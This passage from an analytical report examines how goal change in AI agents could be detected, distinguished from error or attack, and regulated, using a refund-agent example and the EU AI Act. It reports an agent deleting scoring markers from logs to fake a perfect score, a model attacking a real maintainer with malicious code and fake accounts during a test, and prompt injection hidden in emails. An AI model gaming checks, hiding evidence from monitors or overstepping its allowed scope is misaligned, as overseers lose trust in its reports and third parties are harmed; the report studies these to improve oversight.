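| SEAL | Its training data, some training settings and, through these, its weights | The test questions and the reward |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its tools, prompts and workflow | The weights, the coding tests and the rule for choosing which agents to develop |
| Hyperagents | All of its own code, including the procedure for improving itself | The weights, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing agents |

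The objective stayed fixed in all three systems because the researchers chose to keep it outside the part the system could edit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify its evaluation as well, and they report early experiments in which the system modified the rule for choosing agents. A system that could rewrite its own evaluation would come much closer to the ISO/IEC definition of autonomy, because it could change the goal of all its later improvements.

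### A fixed objective that the system gamed

Keeping the objective fixed did not ensure that the Darwin Gödel Machine did what its researchers wanted. In a side experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues used it to address a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the model's context was very long, its output sometimes included false reports of tool use, such as a statement that all tests had passed when it had run none.

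The researchers' software added special markers to the agent's log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the model's own text imitated these markers, the scoring program treated the tool use as invented. One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications, without solving the problem. It had removed the markers from the log, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the scoring program could no longer detect invented tool use. Another agent reached 1.67 without cheating. The researchers had hidden the scoring program from the agents, and they found that this kind of gaming was more frequent when they left it visible.

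The edit changed neither the stated goal nor the scoring rule. Whether the pursued goal changed is debatable, because the system had always kept whatever scored well. The refund agent could do something similar if its provider judged it by the number of refunds paid without receipts. If it could edit its reporting script, it might stop recording whether each refund had a receipt, and the reported number would fall to zero.

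The archive kept the offending change, so the researchers could find and read it. But it looked like routine tidying, with a code comment explaining that the log would now use a "structured format". A reviewer could spot the problem only by knowing what the old markers were for.

### Signals in tools and code

A provider that records an agent's tools, permissions and code at approval can watch for several kinds of change:

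| Signal | Example in the refund agent | What it doesn't settle |
|---|---|---|
| A change in the tool list | A voucher function appears | Whether the agent will use it, and for what |
| A request for permission | The agent asks for access to the marketing database | Why it wants the access |
| New executable code | The agent saves a script that sends email | What the script will do with different inputs |
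| A call outside the approved list | The agent contacts an unknown mail server | Whether it was trying to settle a refund |

A request for permission is especially useful because it comes before the agent acts. Blocked calls are worth recording for a similar reason. An agent that tries to access the marketing database ten times and fails has caused no harm, but somebody should find out why it tried.

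Kaptein and colleagues propose a "policy engine", a program outside the agent that checks each action before it happens. It also checks a hash of the agent's definition at the start of every task, so the agent has to register again when a developer legitimately changes a prompt or adds a tool. Their company develops such software, and the paper contains no experiments, so it is unclear how well the checks work in practice.

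The engine can also check the order of events. Many agents routinely read customer databases and send emails, but an external email sent straight after reading confidential data may be a leak. A plain list of approved tools would allow both steps. If the provider can only read the logs afterwards, for example because another company runs the agent, it can still find the leak but can't prevent it.

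Agents that write code are the hardest to monitor. An approved list that includes "run a program" excludes very little. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that their engine may treat a whole script as a single step and miss what happens inside it. A script could also contact other services without going through the engine. They recommend restricting code execution or running the code in a sandbox, where software outside the agent can control and record the code's connections. In the email example, a sandbox that blocked unknown mail servers would stop the homemade function even if nobody had read its code.

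These signals are much better at revealing a change of scope than a change of goal. The provider can write down much of an agent's scope as a list of permitted tools, databases and recipients. The agent can reach these only through other software, which can check each call against the list. If the agent sends even one email to an unlisted address, an engineer can tell that it has exceeded its scope without having to infer its goal.

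Engineers have no comparable list for a system's goals and still have to infer them from the pattern of many decisions. The homemade email function is obvious once somebody finds the code, but it could serve either the returns policy or an aim of keeping customers from leaving.

Some changes of scope are also hard to see. For example, goodwill payments that no customer asked for may involve only approved tools, data and recipients, so the shop would have to match each payment to a refund request to notice them. This is still easier than inferring a goal, because the shop only has to check whether a request exists.

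## Telling a goal change from adaptation, error or attack

When the refund agent pays a doubtful claim, an engineer can see the payment but not what the agent was trying to achieve. It may have been trying to keep the customer or close the case quickly, or it may have misjudged a photo while applying the returns policy. Watching more similar payments may not help, because all three explanations predict them.

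### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They asked whether a machine could work out what people want from what they do, but the mathematics applies to any agent. They split an agent into two parts. The reward function represents the goal by scoring each possible action in each situation. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts, but different pairs of planner and reward function can produce the same behaviour.

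Any goal can fit any observed behaviour, because there is always a planner that would produce that behaviour from that goal.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner, and they find that the simplest explanations include some absurd ones:

- The agent has no goal and follows a fixed rule that happens to produce this behaviour.
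- The agent's goal is to do exactly what it does, action by action.
- The agent's goal is to avoid exactly what it does, and it always picks the worst action by its own standard.

Each of these explanations needs hardly any more code than a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation needs more, because it has to describe a realistic goal and a realistic set of mistakes. Every sensible explanation has a counterpart of about the same length with the opposite goal. For example, a refund agent that skilfully keeps customers behaves just like one that is trying to drive them away and gets every decision backwards. Nobody would believe the second explanation, but neither the observations nor the preference for simplicity rules it out.

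More data wouldn't solve the problem, since the proof assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. The observer needs an assumption that doesn't come from the observations, such as that the agent is reasonably competent. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so people must share assumptions of this kind. They call their results on simplicity semi-formal because the results depend on using a reasonable programming language, and nobody has settled what counts as one.

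Two assessors could therefore read the same logs and disagree without either making a mistake. An assessor who assumes the refund agent is competent would conclude that it has a new goal, while one who assumes it is error-prone would conclude that it has made errors. A standard that required a finding about goals would have to state which assumption to use.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well an observer can predict an agent's behaviour in new settings, assuming that the agent acts on an internal model of its world. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites Rajcic and Søgaard's argument that behavioural methods falter when several agents interact or when goals are coarse or underspecified. "Keep customers happy" is one such goal.

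Looking inside the model may eventually help tell these cases apart. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that researchers could identify the next step of a programming task from a model's internal activity, several tokens before the model began to carry it out. But a step in a sorting program is only a small, short-lived sub-goal.

### Testing a short list of explanations

In practice an engineer rarely has to consider every possible goal. If the provider suspects three explanations for the doubtful payments, it can write test claims on which they disagree:

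| Suspected explanation | Doubtful claim from a customer who may leave | Doubtful claim from a customer who is closing her account anyway | Valid claim that needs a slow check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads the rule on photos | Pays | Pays | Checks, then pays |
| It is trying to keep customers | Pays | Refuses | Checks, then pays |
| It is trying to close cases fast | Pays | Pays | Pays without checking |

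The first column of claims doesn't help tell the explanations apart, although it probably resembles most of the cases in the shop's records. The other two columns separate them fairly well. If the agent refuses the customer who is leaving anyway but pays the one who might stay, it is hard to believe that it simply misread the photo rule.

These tests can only distinguish between explanations that somebody has thought of, and they assume that the agent pursues its goal with some competence. An agent could also both misread the photo rule and favour customers who threaten to leave. Still, if "keeping customers" predicted the agent's decisions on 200 new claims much better than the returns policy did, that would be useful evidence for a regulator, though not proof.

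### Measuring departure from a baseline

A standard could also avoid the problem by covering only changes in the agent's behavior since its approval. The provider can find these by comparing the agent's decisions at approval with its decisions now, without having to determine what the agent was trying to do.

This is a good reply to Armstrong and Mindermann, but it means the rule would no longer be specifically about goal changes. Adaptation, errors and attacks can also move an agent away from its baseline, so a duty based on departure alone would cover unexplained change in general. Two published schemes show what measuring such departures would involve.

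Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, describe a system for supervising agents while they run. They developed it at the bank Barclays. Its drift detector compares an agent only with its own past behaviour under the same declared goal:

1. Software records the agent's activity as labelled events, such as setting a goal, reading memory, calling a tool or passing a case to a person.
2. For each declared goal, the system records how often each event and tool occurs and in what order. This record is the baseline for that goal.
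3. The system compares recent activity with the baseline. For events, it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of frequencies are. For quantities such as response time, it uses the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether recent values tend to be higher or lower than earlier ones.
4. The threshold for an alarm adjusts to how much the agent's behaviour has varied in the past.
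5. If the agent declares a new goal, the system adopts a new baseline only when the agent's behaviour and the outside context fit the change.
6. An alarm counts as a risk factor, not a violation. It can lead to closer monitoring, a review of permissions or a check by a person.

Using declared goals prevents some false alarms. If the shop moves its agent from refunds to warranty claims, the agent will use different tools, and MI9 would build a separate baseline for the new work. Without the fifth step, an agent could excuse any change in its behaviour by declaring a new goal.

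MI9 might still miss the generous refund agent. The event log records payments of doubtful and good claims alike as calls to the payment service, so the system would detect only that payments had become more frequent. A threshold that adjusts to past variation may also adjust to a slow drift.

The evidence for MI9 is weak on this point. Wang and colleagues tested the whole system on 1,033 invented scenarios and report that it detected 99.81% of violations, compared with 93.98% and 68.52% for two combinations of existing tools. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios and logs and scored the results. The scenarios include prompt injection, stolen access and reward hacking, but goal drift is not among the listed types. Wang and colleagues didn't test the drift detector separately, and they acknowledge that MI9 still needs validation in live use.

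MI9 also grades agents on 12 capabilities, each scored from 0 to 3. An agent gets the top score for goal management if it is capable of "autonomous goal creation, modification, and objective redefinition". That is very close to the ISO/IEC definition of autonomy, but goal management accounts for at most one-twelfth of the total grade.

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes a single number, the Agent Stability Index. It combines 12 measures in four groups:

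| Group | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Whether similar inputs lead to similar answers and reasoning, and whether the agent's confidence matches its accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Which tools the agent uses, in what order and with what settings |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Whether agents that work together agree, hand over tasks efficiently and keep to their roles |
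| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of answers, new kinds of error and how often people have to intervene |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The scheme averages the measures in each group and adds up the weighted averages to get the index. An agent's first 20 interactions are its baseline. The scheme calculates the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and raises an alarm if it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

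A single index can hide a change that affects only one group. If the refund agent became more generous but kept using the same tools in the same way, response consistency might fall while the other groups stayed at 1. The index would then be 0.70 plus 0.30 times the consistency score, so consistency would have to drop below about 0.17 to trigger the alarm. The shop's agent also works alone, so the coordination group is meaningless for it.

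Twenty interactions are too few for a baseline in this kind of work. If the agent normally passes 8% of cases to a clerk, there is a 19% chance that it passes none of the first 20, which would put the baseline at zero. The baseline also comes from the start of use rather than from approval, so an agent that already differed from what was approved on its first day would look stable.

All of Rath's results come from 847 simulated workflows, although the paper's list of limitations refers to financial services data. In the simulation, detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, and task success was 50.6% for drifting systems and 87.3% for stable ones. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions about agents and were not measured on agents in use. The index may be a reasonable list of things to monitor, but there is no evidence yet that 0.75 is the right threshold for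 any real system.

### A rise from 8% to 11%

Simple counts can show a change in behaviour quite convincingly. Suppose a long record shows that the refund agent passes 8% of its cases to a clerk, and over the latest 1,000 cases the rate is 11%. With an unchanged rate, the shop would expect about 80 such cases, and it got 110. The standard error, which measures how much the rate in 1,000 cases typically varies by chance, is

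√(0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0086, or 0.86 percentage points.

The 3-point rise is about 3.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a rise this large well under once in a thousand times.

The calculation assumes that the shop knows the 8% precisely. If that figure came from 1,000 earlier cases, it would be uncertain too, and the difference would be only about 2.3 standard errors. The calculation also treats the cases as independent, but thirty customers who return the same faulty kettle are closer to one event than to thirty.

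A clear change can also be small. The Jensen–Shannon divergence used in MI9 ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and it would be about 0.002 for the split between escalated and other cases. A standard would therefore have to specify whether an alarm depends on how certain or how large a change is.

Neither figure explains the rise, and at least five explanations fit it:

- The shop now sells more expensive products, so more refunds exceed 100 euros. The agent is following the same instructions as before.
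- The agent has learned to recognise forged receipts, as its provider planned, and passes them to a clerk. This is adaptation.
- An update to the underlying model makes the agent misread foreign dates, so it thinks that valid claims are late and asks for help. This is an error.
- Fraudsters hide text in their messages that tells the agent to escalate, because they want to overwhelm the clerks. This is an attack.
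- The agent has started to avoid any case that might earn it a low rating. This may be a goal change.

The provider can rule out some of these explanations by giving the current agent a fixed set of old claims. If it still escalates 8% of them, the incoming claims have probably changed, not the agent. If it escalates 11%, the agent has changed, and the provider can swap old and new instructions and memory to locate the change. Tests to distinguish between possible goals are worth running only after that.

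The escalation rate can also stay at 8% while the goal changes. An agent that had started trying to keep customers might escalate fewer doubtful claims and more complaints, and the two changes could cancel out.

### When few agents have changed

A regulator or a large provider would have to monitor many agents at once, and most of them would presumably have kept their original goals. Suppose 100 of 10,000 agents have shifted to another goal. A detector that catches 90% of shifted agents and wrongly flags 5% of the others would find 90 of the 100, but it would also flag 495 of the 9,900 unchanged agents.

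| | 5% false alarms | 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted agents flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Unchanged agents flagged | 495 | About 50 |
| All agents flagged | 585 | About 140 |
| Share of flagged agents that have shifted | 15% | 65% |

If the detector had a 5% false alarm rate, a rule that suspended every flagged agent would be wrong 85% of the time. At a 0.5% rate, about a third of the suspensions would still be mistakes. The detector would miss ten shifted agents in either case.

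This is why the false positive rate reported for MI9 is a poor guide to its performance in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues divide false alarms by the number of detections, whereas the usual rate divides them by the number of harmless cases. Their measure depends heavily on how common violations are, and about 65% of their scenarios contained an attack. In that mix, about 97% of the alarms from the detector with a 5% false alarm rate would be correct, compared with 15% among the 10,000 agents.

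If the provider retested all 585 flagged agents with an equally good but independent method, 81 shifted agents and about 25 unchanged ones would still be flagged, so about 77% of the remaining alarms would be real. The methods have to be independent because two detectors that both react to a rise in refunds will make the same mistakes after a faulty batch of products.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic used staged screening to search about 481 million records of its models' activity, though for break-ins rather than goal changes. The first stage looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million records, which a Claude model then reviewed. The search found the four serious incidents that the company already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier search of about 141,000 records had found only three of them because it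 had overlooked a set of records. Making a detector more sensitive does little to help with agents that are left out of the monitoring.

### Who or what caused the change

Some classifications make the cause part of the definition. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, an update to the company's list of AI risks, counts a change as goal drift only if the agent pursues a materially different objective and nobody can identify an external instruction behind it. If a user, an attacker, a tool's response or a poisoned document introduced the new direction, Cisco calls the change goal hijacking. It has separate classes for agents that exceed their authority and for agents that game a measure of success. In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, which Cisco classes as exceeding authority.

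Like the definition of a control incident, this separates planted instructions from the agent's own choices, and the two need different remedies. Cisco also judges an agent's whole course of action rather than single messages, so a brief deviation that the agent corrects itself counts differently from one that continues towards harm. A correction by the user doesn't count as self-correction.

However, a finding of "no identifiable external instruction" depends on the records available to the investigator. Suppose a fraudster's email contains hidden text claiming that loyal customers never need receipts. The agent summarises this in its memory in its own words, and the shop deletes old emails after 30 days. An investigator who arrives two months later will find a note written by the agent and no sign of an attack, and may class the change as drift. The provider can reduce this risk by storing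 each note's source with the note.

The furious customer is a harder case, even with perfect records. He demanded a refund without a receipt only for himself, and the agent turned his demand into a general rule. The provider contributed by letting notes affect refund decisions, and the shop may have contributed by judging the agent on customer ratings. An investigator would do better to record who wrote the change, what prompted it and who made it possible than to look for a single culprit. For the note about receipts, the agent wrote the change, a customer's demand prompted it and the provider made it possible.

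Each party leaves different traces. A file's edit history can show whether the agent's account or a manager's account changed the prompt. Training records show what the provider did to the weights, and a new version number may reveal an update by the model's developer. An attacker's influence is most likely to appear in the emails, web pages and tool results that the agent read before it changed.

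### The July 2026 test incident

The best-documented hard case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which in July 2026 was testing how well seven AI models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", and it went beyond the intended scope in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

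Although nobody had asked the model to deceive anyone, UK AISI concludes that it acted to complete its assigned task rather than to pursue a new goal. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, switched off some safeguards and not explicitly ruled out such actions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear to the model to have no solution within its scope. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the model sometimes acted the same way when it had everything it needed.

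For UK AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the case in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They restarted the worst run in a simulator from a summary of the model's work up to that point, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16 included, the model continued the attack in every run. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs.

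This fits a model that was looking for any route to the flag, since a model whose new goal was to harm the maintainer would have had less reason to stop. But the three remaining runs are worrying, and a model with some other goal might also obey a direct order.

A factual mistake doesn't fully explain the attack either. In many of these restarted runs, the model attacked even though it said, when the researchers asked it separately, that an attack would harm a real person. When it argued that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were often invalid, and the invalid ones always supported carrying on. Järviniemi and colleagues think the motivation was probably to complete the assigned task, but they call this "difficult to analyse".

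The strongest evidence against a goal change is that the behaviour recurred in other runs. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested Mythos 5 in 100 other simulated scenarios, and it tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of runs. Seven other models did so in 0% to 32% of runs. This suggests that the model already had this disposition when each run began, rather than acquiring a new goal during the run.

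Whether the model was pursuing its stated goal depends on whether that goal includes the limits on how to reach it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as reliably acting as intended, "including respecting the limits it has been given". By that standard the model was misaligned, but a model can be misaligned from the start without its goal changing. The incident is best classed as using out-of-scope means to reach an assigned goal, so a rule that covers only goal changes would probably have missed it.

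More generally, models' visible reasoning and their behaviour in tests have become less dependable evidence of what they are trying to do.

### Sorting changes to the refund agent

The same edit can fall into different classes depending on who made it and how it affects the agent's decisions. In the table below, "adaptation" means a change that the provider foresaw, tested and documented, as Nannini and colleagues require. "Probable goal change" means a different goal predicts the agent's decisions on new test claims better than an error does, assuming the agent is reasonably competent.

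| Part | Evidence | Cause | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | New wording in replies, but the same decisions on a fixed set of claims | The agent, with permission | Adaptation |
| Prompt | A manager's account replaced "settle refund requests" with "keep customers from leaving" | The shop | Authorised change of the stated goal, which needs new tests |
| Prompt | The agent's account made the same replacement, and its decisions now follow the new text | The agent, with no outside instruction found | Change of the stated goal and probable change of the pursued goal |
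| Memory | Removing the note about receipts restores the old decisions, and no wider pattern appears | The agent, prompted by a customer | Error |
| Memory | A note repeats hidden text from an email | An attacker | Attack |
| Memory | No single note explains the change, but the agent pays doubtful claims only when the customer might stay | The agent, perhaps encouraged by ratings | Probable goal change |
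| Weights | After fine-tuning on highly rated conversations, the agent favours customers who might leave, even with its approved prompt and memory | The provider | Probable goal change, but not self-modification |
| Weights | After an update, the agent misreads foreign dates in every kind of case | The model's developer | Error |
| Tools | A script splits a valid 240-euro refund into three payments | The agent | Out-of-scope means to the assigned goal |
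| Tools | A voucher function appears and the agent starts to use it | The payment company added it | Change of scope |

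## Whether a rule keyed to goal change could be enforced

Suppose a standard required the refund agent's provider to suspend the agent after a probable goal change and get a new approval. A provider that didn't notice the change, or that classed it as adaptation, would keep running the agent unless a regulator could make it comply. To do that, the regulator needs a party responsible for complying, a baseline on file, records of change, a trigger, an inspector with access, and a sanction. The EU AI Act has some version of all six for high-risk systems. It doesn't regulate goal change, but a new rule that did could reuse much of what the Act provides.

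### When the EU's rules apply

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final text of the amending regulation, postpones the main duties. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as judging creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

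The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the definition of a high-risk system, the technical requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers. The rules on monitoring after release, incident reports and inspections are elsewhere in the Act and have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the parts that would help with goal change concern high-risk systems, so they have little practical effect until the definition applies. The version of the refund agent that decides who may pay by instalments will therefore come under these rules in December 2027, while the ordinary version won't come under them at all.

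An agent already on the market by then may stay exempt for longer, because the Act will apply to it only if its design undergoes "significant changes" after that date. The European Parliament and Council explain that once one unit is lawfully on the market, the provider can keep selling others of the same type and model without new duties, as long as the design stays the same. A note that the agent writes to itself probably doesn't change its design, which the provider normally decides. The agent could therefore change its goal and remain exempt.

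### What the Act supplies

| What enforcement needs | What the Act supplies for high-risk systems | What a goal-change rule would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| A party with the duty | The provider, with lighter duties for the deployer | Direct duties for companies that supply tools |
| A baseline | Technical documentation, including a monitoring plan | A saved memory and test claims that an inspector can rerun |
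| Records | Automatic logs | The text and source of each stored note |
| A trigger | Substantial modification or a serious incident | An agreed test for a new goal |
| An inspector | Access to documentation, data and, under conditions, source code | Enough people who can test agents |
| A sanction | Corrective orders, withdrawal from the market and fines | Proof that the goal changed |

The provider has most of the duties, but some safeguards depend on the deployer. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents*, a legal analysis of the Act and its institutions, that providers must design high-risk systems for human oversight and specify the measures deployers should take. The Act does not clearly oblige deployers to take them. The refund agent's provider could tell the shop to have a clerk read the agent's notes every week, but the shop might never do it.

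Companies that supply an agent's tools, such as the payment service, are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the Act relies mainly on contracts to make these companies share information. The Omnibus strengthens this slightly by allowing fines for breaches of Article 25(2) and (4), which cover cooperation with a new provider and written agreements with suppliers.

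The provider's technical documentation has to describe the system and how the provider tested it, but the Act doesn't expressly require a saved copy of an agent's memory. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The guidance would be an easy place to add a proper baseline because that would need no new legislation. However, guidance published on that date would leave providers only three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

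Article 12 requires logs that help identify substantial modifications, and providers and deployers must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months may be too short for an agent that changes gradually, because the logs from the first weeks may be gone before anyone investigates. The logs also don't have to contain the full text of every email that influenced a note.

The Act's existing triggers are poorly suited to goal change. The test for substantial modification depends on compliance and intended purpose, and a "serious incident" means harm such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law. Overpaying refunds is unlikely to count as a serious incident, though unfairly refusing credit might. Once providers establish that the system caused a serious incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood it did, they must report the incident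 within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner in the most serious cases.

Gardhouse and colleagues expect that link to be hard to establish for agents, because harm may come from the model, the tools and the setting together. They also note that a system provider must investigate an incident but has no specific duty to report the results. A regulator might therefore learn that the instalment agent had refused people unfairly without learning that the provider's investigation had found a new goal.

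### Who would inspect the agent

If one company makes both the underlying model and the system, the Commission's AI Office usually enforces the rules. The refund agent and its model come from different companies, so a national market surveillance authority would normally be responsible. That authority can demand documents and datasets, enter business premises without notice, and take a sample of the product for testing. It can get the source code only under certain conditions.

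The AI Office still handles enforcement against the model's developer, so a national inspector who suspected that a model update had changed the refund agent would probably need its help. For systems it supervises itself, the AI Office can now order a company to explain its system and keep all the data needed for an assessment. An order to keep data would be very useful in a goal-change case, but it can't recover notes the company has already deleted.

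Article 99 sets the maximum fine for most breaches of high-risk duties at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies. A small provider with a turnover of 2 million euros could be fined at most 60,000 euros. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on a company under its supervision that refuses an inspection. Customers can complain to an authority, but the Act gives them no right to sue.

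A shortage of staff may be a bigger obstacle to enforcement than a lack of legal powers. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140, spread over six units with many other tasks. METR, a private organisation with a narrower job, evaluating mainly the risks of frontier models acting as agents, had 30 staff. Germany's draft law proposed 100 positions for its national authority, which would also have to run a testing programme and a help desk.

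Pay makes recruitment difficult. According to the same analysis, base pay for senior technical staff is $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office and $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute. The European offices of leading AI companies pay $241,000 to $422,000. The Omnibus entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

An inspector would also spend time on disputes about which rules apply. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses under the Act's risk categories. Adding a goal-change category would give the same inspectors a second, harder classification to argue about.

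### What providers disclose

Inspectors have little public information to start from. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documents 30 widely used agents from companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Salesforce. Experts completed 45 fields for each agent, using public sources and correspondence with developers. The cutoff for choosing agents was 31 December 2025, and the project's website still shows the 2025 edition as its latest.

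| Disclosure | Number of the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| The developer publishes a safety framework | 15 |
| Some third-party testing | 7 |
| Some internal safety results | 5 |
| A safety and evaluation document specific to the agent | 4 |

Of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, 13 operated at the highest levels of autonomy, and only four of those had disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself. Across all 30, Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related fields.

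These figures measure disclosure, not safety. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, and a company may test thoroughly and publish nothing. A regulator could demand results that the public never sees. But without published results, buyers can't compare agents, and outsiders can't alert a regulator when an agent no longer behaves as its provider described.

The index also shows why an inspector should look at agents in use. Companies configure business agents through interfaces that give the user a lot of control, but the finished agents often run with little or no human involvement. An inspector who assessed only the interface would overestimate how closely anyone supervises the refund agent.

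### Controls for a small firm

The online shop may have no engineer who could compare memories or run statistical tests. Voroshilov tested controls meant for firms like this by simulating a small asset manager with 38 staff, no security team, and a compliance consultant for two days a month.

Voroshilov gave four controls to the agent with the vague instructions, which had emailed ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs without them:

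- a statement of its authorised task in every turn
- a contact search that refuses to return ineligible people
- a ledger that compares the authorised scope with what the agent did
- a check of the recipients before each email

With all four controls, the agent emailed no ineligible people in 15 runs, and it reached all 14 eligible clients in 13 of them. With only the ledger and the final check, it tried to email ineligible people between 2 and 12 times per run, and the check stopped every attempt. These runs took 38 to 51 steps, compared with 19 to 25 with all four, because the agent kept trying and failing.

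Voroshilov concludes that the stated task, the restricted search and the final check are each sufficient alone. His tests support this best for the final check. He never tested the restricted search by itself. In the earlier runs, a stated task did not prevent all breaches, although the agent received it only once. Zero breaches in 15 runs is statistically compatible with a true breach rate of up to about 18%. Voroshilov developed the controls himself and has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance.

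The results are still encouraging for rules about scope, since a small firm could afford controls like these. They also show that an inspector who read a sample of the agent's emails would miss the breach, because each email was well written and accurate but went to the wrong recipient. The inspector would learn more from the agent's searches.

None of the controls detects a new goal. They work because software can check whether a client has consented to marketing. There is no simple way to check whether the refund agent honestly finds a customer's explanation plausible. The shop could replace that condition with a checkable one, such as a limit of one refund without a photo per customer per year, but the policy would then be less fair to unlucky customers.

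### Ways around the rule

A duty that begins when somebody detects a goal change gives providers a reason not to test for one. A provider that tests its agent every week will find more changes, and will have to suspend the agent more often, than a competitor that never tests and can truthfully say it knows of no change.

The remedy is to make testing itself the duty, so that a regulator can fine a provider for skipping a test, whatever the agent's goal. The Act's monitoring duty already works somewhat like this, since it doesn't depend on an incident. The drawback is that providers of stable agents have to pay for testing too. Testing the refund agent on 200 claims, with four combinations of old and new instructions and memory and five repeats of each, would take 4,000 runs, or 200 euros per round at an assumed 5 cents per run. Staff time would probably cost more, because somebody has to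 investigate the alarms, many of which will be false. The regulator should also keep some test claims secret, or providers could train their agents to pass.

A provider could also document every conceivable change as planned. For credit decisions, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to read the plan before release. A stricter rule would accept a change as planned only if the plan set a test and a limit for it, much as the FDA does for medical devices. It would also cap the total departure from the original baseline, so that a long series of permitted changes couldn't add up to a different agent. This rule would slow updates and give assessors more work, and useful learning that nobody had foreseen would have to wait for approval.

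Outside review would need qualified assessors. Assessment bodies can apply for specialities listed in the Omnibus, one of which covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". This brings agents into the Act by name, but only to describe what an assessor is competent to assess, without creating any duties specific to agents.

A rule would be harder to enforce for self-hosted agents because there may be no provider monitoring them. Somebody who runs OpenClaw on a home computer has the agent's instructions, memory and logs, while the software's developers may not know the agent exists. MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator, for example, published only the final version of the agent's instruction file. The Act's duties for deployers also exclude people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

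Developers could release such software with logging on and the goal file locked, but users who control the program can change those settings. A stronger remedy is for the services that agents use, such as payment companies and code-hosting sites, to require each agent to sign its requests cryptographically and to refuse agents that no accountable person has registered. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page reports that only one of the index's 30 agents, ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests this way. A signature could help an investigator find the operator, but it wouldn't help them learn anything about the agent's goal. Services would have to pay for the checks, and people with good reasons to stay anonymous would lose access.

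A regulator would also have to decide whether copies of an agent count as one product or many. Suppose 200 shops use the same refund agent, and each copy keeps its own notes. After a year, one copy may have become generous, another suspicious, and most may have barely changed. If the regulator treats them as one product, it is unclear whether it should suspend all 200 because of one bad copy. If it treats them as 200 products, each needs its own baseline and tests, and one round of tests would cost 40,000 euros at the price above.

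Testing a sample would take less work but would be unreliable. If four of the 200 copies had changed, a random sample of 20 would miss all four about 65% of the time. The provider would have to test 105 copies to reduce that chance below 5%. A sensible compromise would be to approve the common version once, keep a separate record for each copy, and, whenever one copy changes, require a wider search for the same cause, such as a rating system that all the shops use. The provider could also make every copy share one reviewed memory, but then a harmful note that passed the review would affect every shop.

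### NIST's proof and one-off certification

A single certificate may seem worthless if an agent can change after its assessment. In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists, as support for replacing "one and done" security with continuous monitoring and updates. The proof's subject is narrower than the announcement suggests.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers a fixed set of guardrails that is meant to block forbidden prompts. He treats the guardrails as a checker that can verify proofs, and adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

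1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text.
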